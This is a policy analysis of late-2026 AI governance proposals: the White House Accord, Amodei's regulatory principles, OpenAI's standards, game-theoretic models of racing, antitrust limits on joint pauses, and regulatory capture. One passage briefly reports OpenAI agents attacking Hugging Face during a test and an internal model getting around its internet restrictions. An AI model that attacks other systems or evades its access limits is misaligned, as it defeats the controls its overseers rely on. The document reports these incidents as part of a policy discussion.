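### Promises and duties already in place

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of its wording. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will also assess it. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

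The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a developer with modest safety goals can pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also has no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

The Accord's main strength is its coverage. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia all signed on the same day, whereas Meta and xAI took 17 months to follow Anthropic's first safety framework with their own. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism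 and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves room for its steps to become law later.

Companies under competitive pressure have policed themselves badly before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

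Some American states have gone further than the Accord by making duties compulsory, though the duties are light. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several recent state laws that require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Anthropic supported these laws but now considers transparency alone insufficient. One reason it is insufficient is that a company can satisfy the law with one document while governing itself by another. Zvi noted that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

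Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report to regulators. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, considers this a way to raise safety practices at all companies at once.

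The table compares these instruments with the two proposals of 30 November.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Legal force in December 2026 | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Submit certain frontier models for review before release | Voluntary | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Run internal controls and have outsiders assess them | Voluntary | No |
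| State laws such as SB 53 | Describe and publish safety practices | Binding | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report | Binding | Not directly |
| Amodei's five principles | Pass tests, admit evaluators, wait between models and meet safety standards | Proposal | Yes |
| OpenAI's shared standards | Prove safeguards before passing each capability threshold | Proposal | Yes, if someone enforces them |

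Trump's executive order partly restored the safety review he had abolished. He signed it 17 months after revoking President Biden's order, which had placed mandatory requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought stricter rules might be needed later. By 30 November, he was proposing a broader law for companies at or near the frontier.

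Under the proposal, developers would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. A government agency, or an outside group it approved, would test the models and audit the companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release or stop the company from training or using it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

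The power over internal use matters because a regulator that could only block sales would have had no power over either the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test or the internal model that got around its internet restrictions in September.

Amodei would also require companies to accept embedded evaluators. This would address the weakness of the current arrangements, in which each company negotiates its own terms. Zvi supports all of this but doubts it would be strong enough. The major developers already test their models before release, and he expects that xAI or Meta could write a risk report that technically complied with the law but revealed little. An agency that could reject a report and block the model's release would be harder to satisfy, provided its staff were able to judge the contents.

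#### A waiting period between models

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. UA.News reported that safety work would get narrow exceptions.

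The wait would slow developers little at today's pace and much more if AI research sped up. Suppose a developer's newest model could produce a successor in 120 days, while the previous model would need 180. During a 60-day wait, the previous model does a third of the work. The newest model then does the rest in 80 days, so the successor takes 140 days instead of 120, or 17% longer. Now suppose both models work four times faster and would need 30 and 45 days. The previous model finishes the job before the wait ends, so the successor takes 45 days instead of 30, or 50% longer. The wait would also give researchers time to study the newest model before it helped to build anything.

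The fifth principle would limit frontier AI development directly. UA.News described two ways to do this. A law could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid training and deploying models above a certain capability unless they met matching safety standards. Amodei prefers the second, which rewards companies for solving safety problems sooner by letting them proceed. It also avoids a danger in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where limits on computing power can make a concentrated industry slower but less safe. But the second approach requires somebody to measure both capability and safety well enough to defend the decision against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

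#### OpenAI's position

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before it builds a more capable model. OpenAI goes further and would limit how far AI may surpass people, even if the AI appeared to share their aims. Altman and Brockman argue that people could still lose control of a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood what it was doing.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that OpenAI's proposals for superintelligence left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting, but common measurements do not stop a company that ignores them.

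Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, is hard to compare across companies. It also misses gains from letting a model reason step by step, so a developer could make its system far more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

### When rivals can hold back without a law

Competitors sometimes restrain themselves if each can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two profit-maximising firms would do so. Each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Disaster is possible beyond a safety threshold, which advances at a speed *g*, below full speed. A firm's income rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A disaster would end both firms' income.

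In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk above the threshold is a constant, λ. If two tied firms have just reached the threshold and discount future income at a rate *r*, each is worth the following multiple of its current yearly income:

*if both keep pace with safety: 1 / (r − g(α − β))*

*if both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)*

Keeping pace is worth more when

*λ > (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right-hand side is the extra income growth that the firms get by racing. Suppose income grows by 20% a year when both develop at full speed, safety advances half as fast, and *r* is 30%. Keeping pace with safety gives the firms 10% growth, and racing adds 10 points. They therefore prefer to keep pace only if the risk of disaster is above 10% a year. At a risk of 15%, keeping pace is worth five years' income and racing is worth four. At a risk of 5%, racing is worth 6.7.

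A 5% yearly risk of catastrophe would be appalling for society, but the firms in this example would accept it because they count only their own lost income. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to others. So a law would still be needed even if rivals trusted each other perfectly.

A shared interest in keeping pace does not guarantee that firms will do it. The danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. If two firms are tied and one races, the other would lose income by pausing without reducing the risk. If one firm leads, the danger stops growing when it pauses. If the risk is high enough, the leader will pause even though its rival is catching up at full speed, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risks, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria. Even safety research that advances almost as fast as capability does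 not always rule out racing.

In that intermediate range, a common rule might need little enforcement. Each firm would know what to expect of the other, and once both were following the rule, neither would gain by breaking it.

#### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

A firm in this model can resume development at any time, which deters its rival from cheating. If one firm speeds up, the other sees it and follows at once, so the first gains almost no lead and both end up racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, so it cannot respond this way.

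Frontier developers can hide what they are doing because they use new models internally before releasing them. In the previous example, suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and new models stay private for six months. A firm that secretly switches from half speed to full speed gains three months' worth of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival notices. Once the new models are on sale, this gain raises the firm's income by about 10% and lowers the rival's by about 5%. If models stayed private for only three months, both effects would be half as large.

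Anthropic's training delay shows how hard it is for competitors to verify that a developer has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see training begin. The delay is probably real, because the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But OpenAI or Google would want better evidence before slowing down in response.

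People usually defend embedding evaluators in AI companies as a way to protect the public, but it could also benefit rival developers if companies let the evaluators confirm publicly when a training run had started or stopped. A law requiring every developer to disclose this information would help more, since each would learn about the others while revealing its own plans.

### What rivals may agree under antitrust law

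Developers that can observe each other might still want an explicit agreement, such as a promise to pause together if a model fails a safety test. American antitrust law makes this risky because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

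Felstead (2026) stresses in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that an agreement's legality depends on its details. The table gives a rough ranking based on his analysis.

| Conduct | Likely position |
|---|---|
| One developer pauses by itself | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Developers exchange information about cyber threats | Exempt under a 2015 law on cybersecurity |
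| Developers test released models together or share safety methods | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Developers give each other unreleased models or confidential research | Less certain |
| Developers agree to pause together | Doubtful, because it restricts output |
| Developers agree on prices or divide customers between them | Illegal |

A joint pause would be the most useful agreement for safety, but it is also among the legally riskiest. It would keep new products off the market, and agreements to limit production are a classic target of the Sherman Act. Even an agreement that would survive in court can seem too risky to a company's lawyers. Felstead suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they tested each other's models in 2025.

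OpenAI promised in its charter that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting the rival would require the rival's consent, and doing so while also ceasing to compete might amount to an illegal agreement to limit production.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already keeps joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The act doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses triggered by specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability. The pauses would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also suggests an exemption for sharing information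 about AI risks, modelled on the one for cyber threats.

Some remedies would not need Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and state that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, although this takes more work.

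The suspicion behind antitrust law is reasonable here. If three companies agreed to delay their next models for a year, they could sell their existing ones for longer without fear of being overtaken, and they might call this safety even if the danger were small. Felstead's time limits and reviews would make that harder. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. The Accord is not a law, so it gives the signatories no antitrust exemption for anything they agree at their meetings.

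### Whether rules protect the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit, often by hindering new competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025 and repeated the charge after Amodei's September essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reported his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

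Chinese critics also argue that common rules would protect the American companies now in the lead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that American companies wanted "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and safety tests would slow smaller rivals more than the leaders. The newspaper also cited Anthropic's recent commitments to buy computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon, as evidence that it did not really want to slow down.

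That spending is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company caught in a race can buy chips and still sincerely want a common limit. The critics have interests too, since Le Pogam runs an AI company and Global Times speaks for a government whose developers are trying to catch up.

The economic argument that common rules favor large companies is sound for some rules. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with $100 million would pay half. The rule would drive out the smaller company even if its models were harmless. But if the rule applied only to developers near the frontier, the smaller company would pay nothing.

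| Rule | Likely effect on competitors |
|---|---|
| Every AI developer needs an expensive licence | Shuts out small companies |
| Duties apply only above a high level of capability | Spares small companies, but burdens those about to reach the frontier |
| New models need approval, but existing ones are exempt | Protects companies that already have strong models |
| Models that advance the frontier must wait before helping to build others | Slows the leader most and lets followers catch up |
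| Companies must be able to monitor users and withdraw a model | Excludes open-weight models |
| Federal law overrides stricter state laws | Protects every regulated company, and helps those with the most influence in Washington |

Amodei's proposal falls mostly on the less suspect side of this table. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier, leave most stricter state laws in place and keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed the new rules. The waiting period would often hurt the leader more than anyone else, and a company seeking protection would want the opposite. This effect would be smaller if the same wait also applied to a follower's catch-up model.

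Anthropic's lobbying supports the critics' case better than the essay does. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News, citing Semafor, reported that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Anthropic had said publicly that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

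The economist Alex Tabarrok defends the companies on different grounds. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are wary of the industry. This is a fair reply while Congress is debating broad principles, but it is less reassuring about details such as the tests a model must pass, which an agency would settle later with few people watching. The Accord carries more of this risk than Amodei's bill, since the largest companies will write its standards at their own meetings.

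#### Open-weight models

Rules can unintentionally exclude open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model after an accident. A developer can do none of these once people have downloaded the model's weights. A law that required such safeguards for every model would in practice ban open weights, even for models that could do little harm.

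For very capable models, the same exclusion might be justified. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM 5.3 are an early sign of the danger. A rule could treat open and closed models alike below a certain level of danger and require developers to keep control of models above it. The different treatment would then have a safety reason. If legislators set the level just above the leading companies' existing products, they would be protecting those companies from competition. A level based on tests of what attackers can do with a model would be easier to defend.

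### The limits of a national rule

A country can set conditions for foreign companies that sell to its residents, but it has little power over what they train at home. Downloadable models cross borders easily. Global Times cited a report by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the site, more than American models.

What the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Amodei estimated that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead were nine months and a law slowed American progress by 25%, Chinese developers who kept their current pace would gain three months a year and catch up after three years. A six-month lead would last two years. Chinese developers might also slow down, since followers gain from imitating the leader, or they might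 catch up sooner if the law encouraged researchers and investors to move abroad.

Some common rules would not help China catch up. If every American developer had to protect its model weights better, foreign rivals would find it harder to steal them, and the American lead would last longer. Reporting incidents takes developers little time. The concern about China applies most to rules that limit how fast developers can move, but those rules also do the most to reduce the pressure to race.

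Amodei wants the United States to use export controls on advanced chips to preserve its lead while American companies slow down, and to seek a safety agreement with China. These aims conflict because, to Chinese analysts, a country that restricts China's access to chips and then asks it to pace its research appears to be protecting its own position. China's foreign ministry answered his September essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he has welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

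Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If they do, neither country would need to trust the other's motives, but each would need to find out quickly if the other sped up. Governments use a hotline to report accidents after they happen, and it would not reveal a secret training run. For the two countries to hold back, they would need something closer to the access METR has at Anthropic, which neither government has offered the other.
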